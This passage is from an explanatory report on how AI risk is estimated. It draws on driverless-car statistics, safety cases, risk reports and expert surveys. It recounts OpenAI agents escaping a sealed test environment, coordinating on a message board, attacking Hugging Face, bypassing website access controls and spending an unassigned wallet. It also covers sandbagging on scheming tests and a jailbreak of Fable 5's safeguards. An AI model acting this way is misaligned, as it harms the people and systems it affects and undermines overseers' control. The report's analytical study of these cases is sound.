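The record is also an average over many versions of the software. Waymo's total stood at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the cars drove more than a third of all their miles in the first half of 2026. A fault introduced by a June release would hardly have changed the total. New places raise a similar problem. None of the cities in the data gets much snow, but Waymo said in July 2026 that it was preparing to drive without human drivers in Denver, which does.

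### Counting incidents without counting use

American regulators require driverless-car operators to report crashes but not mileage. The IIHS researchers counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, including some with a human supervisor on board. The three companies' crash rates can't be compared, because only Waymo's mileage was available. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, also complain that the federal data lack mileage.

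Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. In the more serious rear-end crashes, for example, driverless cars were about an eighth as likely as human drivers to be the one that ran into the other. This method can cover every operator, but it can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people. It also works only because operators have to report all their crashes, so no one chooses which ones are counted.

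General-purpose AI has neither a complete list of incidents nor a total number of tasks to compare them with. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it. These cases are useful evidence of what agents can do, but the rate of misbehaviour depends on how many tasks the agents carried out. It would be a thousand times lower with a billion tasks than with a million. OpenAI hasn't published the number, and it cautions that its reports don't show how often such behaviour happens, according to *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026).

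Even with a total, the 19 would be a poor basis for a rate. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour and to cases that challenge assumptions about safety. That is a sensible way to choose cases for researchers, but it leaves out the repeats needed to estimate a rate. After outsiders revealed that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the event because it resembled ones already published, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Other outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

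Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. The models in use then may have behaved worse, or OpenAI may have run more agents in those months or searched the records from them more carefully after the trouble in July. OpenAI found three of the June cases only in August or September, so a recent month with few known cases may not have been fully checked yet.

Comparing companies is no easier. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent AI evaluator METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The likelier explanation for this gap is that Anthropic described more of its incidents in enough detail for METR to use, not that its agents misbehave seven times as often.

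The published cases also come mostly from development and testing, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026), so they aren't really a record of customers' use. The companies hold that record themselves. Outside evaluators need to know how models behave in realistic conditions, so OpenAI researchers have asked whether public collections of chats could serve as a substitute. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes this as bridging private evidence and public evaluation.

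Companies could publish totals, but they would first have to choose a unit. A mile of city driving is roughly the same for a human driver and a self-driving car, but an agent's task may be a single web search or a week of programming. A better unit would be an occasion when an agent could have exceeded its permissions, though someone would have to recognise those occasions in the records. There is also no human comparison group, because nobody has counted how often human contractors look at files they shouldn't.

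### A failed claim of containment

In mid-2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a difficult cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off environment. About 1,200 of them found one another on a message board that one agent had set up, and about 700 joined a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

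OpenAI's staff had found and cleaned up an earlier escape. Two days later the agents broke out again and nobody noticed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Staff had wrongly believed that the environment was sealed, and then that they had fixed it.

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, confirmed that the agents had used the message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their report is good evidence about that week, but it can't show how many smaller escapes came before it.

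OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and held back a larger training run because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by thezvi.

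Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their testing environments. Strictly speaking, an agent's escape showed that they couldn't guarantee it before either. One escape disproves a guarantee unless the guarantee depended on an assumption that failed. Here the failed assumption was that the environment was sealed, which was most of what the company was guaranteeing.

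The same escape is very weak evidence of how often containment fails. If OpenAI had run 100 tests of this size and one had led to a break-in, the observed rate would be 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Outsiders don't know how many comparable tests there actually were. Counting the 1,200 agents instead doesn't help much, because they didn't fail independently. One opened the message board and the others joined it.

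Smart Cities Dive reports that after the IIHS study came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American road-safety officials, said people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. He is right when the claim is about a rate, but if Waymo had promised that its cars would never hit anyone, one video of a Waymo car hitting someone would disprove it.

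### Clean records and new models

A few years without a disaster don't show that the risk is low. Suppose chatbots go four years without helping anyone carry out an attack that kills thousands. If such attacks happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of four years without one would still be about 82%. By the rule of three, four years without an attack can't rule out, at 95% confidence, an average rate as high as three attacks every four years.

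Nearly all of the billions of conversations in those years were about homework, recipes and computer code. The relevant trials are serious attempts by people with the skill and the will to build a weapon, and there may have been very few of them. If 30 such people had tried and failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be about 10%.

The risk of failures that affect many copies of a system at once is also hard to estimate from its record. Waymo's crashes mostly happen one at a time, so 271 million miles provide many chances to observe one. But the cars share their software, and a bad update could affect thousands of them on the same day. For these common-cause failures, the number of trials is closer to the number of updates than to the number of miles. The same problem applies to a chatbot with millions of users.

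A clean record is weaker still as evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things the last one couldn't. An agent that can't break out of a sandbox will have a perfect record of staying inside, whatever it would do if it could leave. A good record may also depend on monitoring that works less well on the next model, as OpenAI found with Astra, according to Fortune (2026). Rates can also improve between models. Anthropic's rate of sandbox violations fell from 39% to 3.1%, so the old rate would have overstated the new one more than tenfold.

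Waymo partly solves this problem by assessing each new version of its software before release, then using the crash record to check whether its assessments were right. Over many releases, a good record becomes evidence that the assessment process works, and that evidence applies to the next version better than evidence about any single earlier version does. An AI company could do the same by recording before each release how often it expects the model to fail, then publishing the failures along with the amount of use. OpenAI has made a start on the prediction step by replaying old conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave.

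## Expert judgement and safety cases

A company deciding whether to release a model may have a proof about one component, some test results, an experiment on its filters and a record of how the previous model behaved. None of these gives the probability of the disaster the company fears most, so someone has to judge what the evidence as a whole implies. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers set out that judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

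### The parts of a safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through an example about hacking. They started from a published template and filled in part of it with invented details. In simplified form, that part looks like this:

- Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - The AI would not make attackers who use known methods more dangerous, even without safeguards.
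  - The AI poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.
    - The company would detect a new kind of attack and take the AI offline within seven days.
      - Its monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
      - Staff revise the safety case within five days.
      - Staff take the AI offline within one day of learning that the top claim is false.
    - A new kind of attack made with AI would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days.

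Each claim depends on the claims indented below it. Jobs of one day, five days and one day take seven days in total only if each starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the case must state this as a separate claim, called a side-claim. Stating it openly gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

The lowest claims depend on evidence. For the claim about taking the AI offline, the company might cite a successful test of its emergency procedure and add a side-claim that the test resembled a real emergency. Sometimes the evidence concerns something slightly different from the claim. To support the $1 billion limit, the company points out that no earlier attack of a new kind did more damage than that in the week after its discovery. The company then has to explain, in a side-claim, why attacks made with AI would be no worse.

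Critics look for reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Safety engineers call these reasons defeaters. One defeater here is that managers may ignore the emergency procedure when a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money. Another is that attackers try to stay hidden, and some do so for much longer than a day. The company has to refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to address it, or record it as a small remaining risk that it accepts. Until then, every claim that depends on the point in doubt counts as unsupported.

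Some doubts can't be handled this way. Nobody can test an AI for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the company promises to watch for them after release. If the monitoring might miss some, the company should estimate how much harm those attacks could do, but it can't, because it doesn't know what they are. Barrett and colleagues suspect this problem will come up in many AI safety cases.

Even if every supporting claim in the example is true, a new kind of attack could still do $1 billion of damage, so the argument can't justify a claim of "no risk". A company may be able to justify more confidence in a weaker claim, such as that the chance of losses above $1 billion is at most 1%.

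### How confidence adds up

Barrett and colleagues used Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to calculate a probability for the example. The method requires an argument to be logically sound before anyone assigns probabilities to it. For illustration, Barrett's team assumed 60% confidence that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, 90% that staff would revise the safety case in time, and 80% that staff would take the AI offline in time. The seven-day claim depends on all three of these and four side-claims being true.

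If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply. The three main ones give 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43, and the side-claims bring the result down to about 0.2. A more cautious calculation adds up the doubts:

confidence in the whole ≥ 1 − (sum of the doubts about the parts)

The three main claims contribute doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, and the side-claims bring the total above 1, so the calculation can't guarantee any confidence.

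For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, a company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. The cautious formula shows how quickly the demand grows with a stricter target or a longer argument:

| Confidence wanted in the whole | Needed in each of 7 parts | Needed in each of 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.95% |
| 99% | 99.86% | 99.99% |

A complete safety case has many more than seven parts, and Barrett and colleagues expect companies to find it very hard to reach 99.3% confidence in any claim about what people will do in an emergency.

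Separate lines of argument can help. If either of two arguments is enough to support a claim, the claim is in doubt only if both are wrong. As with layered filters, the gain is large only if the arguments don't share a mistake.

The numbers have other weaknesses. The claims about monitoring, revision and shutdown may rely on the same budget and staff, so they are not independent. A thorough case that breaks its argument into many small steps gets a lower score than a careless one that skips them. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result to correct for this, but the result then depends on their opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute figures mean little and recommend using them for comparisons. In the example, raising the 60% claim to 90% would lift the product from 0.2 to 0.3, while making the 90% claim certain would lift it only to about 0.22. The company should therefore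 work on its monitoring first, and that conclusion would hold despite fairly large errors in the inputs.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners about numerical methods for assessing confidence, of whom 13 viewed the methods negatively and one positively. They also cite an earlier review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that such methods sometimes gave implausible results and that their proponents usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

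Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the experts and told them to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, the panel's probabilities were closer to how often the events happened than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

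The panel then estimated how likely each of eight objections to the hacking case was to be valid. It gave 69% to the objection that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and 67% to the objection that developers have a reason not to shut systems down. The second figure fits poorly with the 80% confidence assumed for a prompt shutdown. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which Barrett and colleagues count as a strength of the method. But copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake. Nobody can check estimates about a hypothetical safety case against real outcomes, and the test on past events is only weak evidence that these percentages are right.

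### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

People who write a safety case for their own company's product usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues compare them to defence lawyers and recommend that outsiders act as prosecutors. They mention a missile-defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what happened when Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues took the prosecution's role themselves. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. The argument has two premises:

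1. To cause severe harm this way, an AI needs both stealth as good as that of the best humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as who is watching it.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth, because ordinary checks let through one bad change to a powerful system. The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's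 loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which they had to choose themselves because Google DeepMind hadn't defined the term.

The evidence for the second premise came from tests. The reviewers asked how much more likely the results were if the model lacked an ability than if it had it. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a model lacks an ability, and a model without the ability would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, a failed test raises that confidence to 95%. But a model with the ability could fail 60% of the time if the test is a poor stand-in for real stealth, or if the model might fail on purpose. A failed test then raises confidence only to about 61%.

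The reviewers judged that the results moderately confirmed the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on these tasks. They found only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth or situational awareness that would matter in real use. The awareness tests covered few behaviours, the stealth tests overlapped, and Google DeepMind hadn't shown that the model was performing as well as it could. The reviewers considered putting numbers on the strength of the evidence but published none, because the inputs were too subjective and the test results weren't independent.

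The second premise should be easier to establish because it requires only that the model lack one of the two abilities. If someone is 70% sure that the model lacks stealth and 70% sure that it lacks awareness, and the two doubts are independent, that person can be 91% sure that it lacks at least one. But a model that deliberately fails tests would probably fail both kinds, in which case the second set of tests adds little evidence.

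Weak confirmation doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro had these abilities. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter its developer's bias, and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They also couldn't tell whether the company had used the document to decide on a release or written it as research. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument along with its tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

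The argument may not apply for long. The reviewers point out that developers want their models to understand their circumstances, because this makes them more useful. A safety case that depends on a model lacking this awareness therefore needs to state what evidence would invalidate it. In the UK AISI test, Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which suggests that the half of the argument about missing awareness is already hard to make for the newest models.

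### Objections from safety engineers

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without most of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until the system goes out of use. Most AI safety cases cover only the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because testers didn't find anything wrong, whereas test flights are only one part of the evidence that an aircraft is safe.

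Feakins and colleagues also found technical mistakes. The template that Barrett and colleagues later expanded links evidence directly to the claim that an AI poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that exist to confirm a decision the company has already made.

Feakins and colleagues accept that AI needs some new techniques, but think the older lessons still apply. Someone might object that the old methods don't suit a chatbot, which gets most of its behaviour from training. But a developer can still record, for example, why it left certain weapons material out of the training data, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning unreadable. These decisions would be useful evidence even if nobody fully understood the resulting model. The reviewers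 of the Google DeepMind case reached a similar conclusion, noting that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never accept product tests without evidence about the organisation and its processes.

Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, which he thinks lead to bad reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides object to putting together an argument at the end to justify a release.

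A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but AI has made safety cases much easier to produce. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI can now generate a coherent case that nobody involved really understands. They propose that whoever approves a release should have to explain the argument, predict how the system will behave and state what they don't understand. They have designed tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

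### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports that summarise its overall risk judgements in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from a new model, Mythos Preview, as very low but higher than for earlier models. The August 2026 report, which ran to 186 pages, raised the rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings to "low".

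Anthropic attributed this last change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In the terms of the safety-claim template, the company was less confident about the size of the risk, but did not say it had measured a larger one. One word expresses both the probability p and the confidence c, so a reader who sees only "low" can't tell which of them changed.

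According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a cybersecurity writer's summary, Anthropic also disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. The company therefore changed its earlier rating for some chemical and biological risks to a worse one. A rating can only reflect what the company knows about its safeguards, and it had been wrong about this one for almost a year.

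METR has examined in detail the basis for one of these ratings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gave a rating of very low to the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that an AI able to do research without people could speed up the development of AI or weapons beyond anyone's control. Anthropic's models already scored too well on most of its tests for the results to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

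The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and four then agreed that the chance was below 50%, while the fifth never answered the question directly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic also told employees it would use the survey to decide whether the model had passed a danger threshold, and METR thinks this could have nudged them towards reassuring answers. METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity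 have made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

METR nevertheless agreed with the rating. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A correct rating can therefore come from a poor argument, and readers of the February report alone couldn't have known that this one was correct. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" and surveying more people.

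Outside review has its own limits. Anthropic gave METR non-public material but could have vetoed publication of the review. It didn't veto the review or remove any text, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

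### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk from AI.

Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, said the company had worked on quantifying risks for four years and that the process was complicated. He said its reports explain how likely it thinks certain threats are, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Google's Alice Friend said there is currently no scientific basis rigorous enough for assigning precise probabilities to certain catastrophic risks. Meta's Shane Cahill said he didn't want to be imprecise.

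OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know the chance of catastrophe, and that it didn't matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She added that companies should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Menin called the answer flippant. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026) reports that she concluded no company present could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic.

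Graham and Friend may both be right. "Low" is a rough estimate of likelihood, not a precise probability, and METR's review supports Friend's doubt that the evidence could justify anything more precise. Graham and Friend differ over whether a company should publish a rough judgement. Publishing seems better, because METR could criticise Anthropic's survey only after Anthropic had reported what its rating depended on. A company that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to release the model, and releasing it implies that somebody thought the risk was small enough.

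Dwyer proposed what amounts to a safety case, but how strong the case must be depends on the size of the risk. If even a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, a company needs more than 99% confidence that its model is under control. For an argument with only seven parts, that means about 99.86% confidence in each one. No published safety case comes close to this.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, gave the council a much higher estimate. He said that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. His estimate depends on judgement as much as the companies' ratings do.

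### What 272 experts agreed on

Asking many experts reduces reliance on any one person's judgement. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. The specialists came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They rated the severity of the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy.

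On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical and affordable countermeasures, both figures fell to about 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%. No risk was below 5% in either scenario.

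Adding up these probabilities would be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the catastrophes all happened together or not at all, the chance would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be related and didn't ask the experts for a combined figure.

The result also depends heavily on the definition of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a different panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. These figures are many times lower than those of Saeri and colleagues, but the two panels may not disagree much, because $100 billion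 is a far lower threshold than hundreds of millions of deaths. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. If Saeri and colleagues' experts counted losses over the whole five years, cybercrime at that rate could pass $100 billion, though AI would not be responsible for all of it.

The method of averaging also affects the result. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the institute reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%.

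Agreement reached in this way is still useful. The experts could read one another's reasons and correct misunderstandings about what a question meant, so some of the remaining disagreement is probably real. The panel's rankings are more reliable than its percentages, since a mistake that shifts every answer in the same direction doesn't change their order. The experts largely agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI are most responsible for dealing with these risks.

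Agreement among experts can't show that the percentages are right. Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The 95% interval for the highest figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but it reflects only how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. Surveying thousands more would narrow the interval without correcting mistakes they have in common, which are likely because they read the same papers and follow the same news. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, unlike weather forecasters, who can check their predictions the next day. The survey also asked about AI in general, so a company can't use it to show that a particular model is safe or unsafe, though it could help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand.

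Forecasts of more ordinary events can be checked against what happens. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because both models had already been released. Experts who do well on many such questions deserve more trust on similar ones, but it is much less clear that this skill helps them estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

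## A government demand for guardrails that cannot be bypassed

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government's order took both offline three days later. Anthropic had claimed that its safeguards made misuse much less likely. Officials learned that someone had got past the safeguards and treated this as proof that the product was unsafe. One bypass, like the escape of OpenAI's agents, disproves a guarantee of safety but is weak evidence about how often such failures happen.

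### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 too dangerous for public release and gave it to selected partners who defend computer systems, but offered Fable 5 to everyone. Filters on Fable 5 blocked dangerous requests about hacking and biology, and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. A spokesperson told Semafor that without safeguards Fable 5 would be exceptionally strong at finding and exploiting software flaws.

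Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* repeats the company's launch claims. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic suspected no company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow, meaning each unlocks only a specific behaviour, or very difficult to find. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks and shut them down.

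The claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it might seem. By the rule of three, even 3,000 hours of testing without one shows only that similar testers would need about 1,000 hours or more on average to find one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that, by Anthropic's own account, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently didn't count this as universal, so its claim depends partly on how it defines the term.

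On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

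At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

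### Two accounts of the same bypass

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly", Sacks said, and would lift them once Anthropic patched the flaw. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

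Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence. Both accounts of Friday's talks could be true, since officials could have asked for a withdrawal without supplying the technical details that Anthropic needed to judge the request.

Later tests supported Anthropic's view of what Amazon had demonstrated. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon research at Anthropic's request, reached a similar view. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she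 writes that the model did the kind of work defenders need every day.

These comparisons show that the demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but they don't rule out that the technique could do more. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. A test that weak models pass can't show how much of a strong model's ability a bypass has unlocked. That would require trying the technique on flaws that other models can't find. Anthropic, which knows the model best but also had the most to lose from a different answer, says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

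More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. The letter is good evidence of how much defenders value these models. But Moussouris, who also signed, believed she was the only outside expert who had read the research, so the letter is much weaker evidence of how serious this bypass was.

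The government had a better argument than the one Sacks made. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the standard Mythos had set. A bypass matters more when the model behind the guardrail can do more damage. Suppose Fable 5's safeguards failed half as often as Opus 4.8's, but a successful attacker could do ten times as much harm. Fable 5 would carry five times the risk. This reasoning could justify stricter treatment of Fable 5, but only if the bypass gave access to the extra capability. Nobody has published evidence that it did.

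The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

### Patching one hole or closing them all

Sacks publicly asked Anthropic only to fix one known flaw. A developer can do that and measure the result. But Wired reported on 17 June that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could circumvent, which is a demand for a guarantee.

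Security experts answered that no one could meet this demand. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that anyone who works closely with AI models knows that people can get around their safeguards, so what matters is how severe a breach is and how fast the company responds. Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix even the reported behaviour, because removing it would make the model worse at repairing software.

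Part of the difficulty is the trade-off between missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests, which Anthropic's weapons filters also faced. Suppose a filter gives each request about computer security a danger score and blocks everything above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
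|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 39% |

To miss nothing, a filter must block everything. A better filter would improve the trade-off. If the averages were 6 apart instead of 4, the filter could miss 0.1% of harmful requests while blocking only about 0.2% of harmless ones. But in computer security, an attacker and a defender may send exactly the same request. No filter can tell them apart from the text alone, so the developer needs to know who is asking. Anthropic says it expects to block work such as writing exploits until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

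Moussouris's objection therefore applies to a filter that has to judge requests by their text alone. It doesn't show that Anthropic could do nothing about the reported technique, and the company soon blocked most uses of it.

### What the government accepted

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

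This falls short of a guardrail that nobody can bypass, even for that one technique. An attacker can try it repeatedly, so the protection also depends on monitoring to detect repeated attempts. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when it ordered the shutdown.

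Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department was withdrawing the controls after evaluating "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. The government settled for a lower risk and a promise to keep working on it, which is close to what Anthropic had offered at launch.

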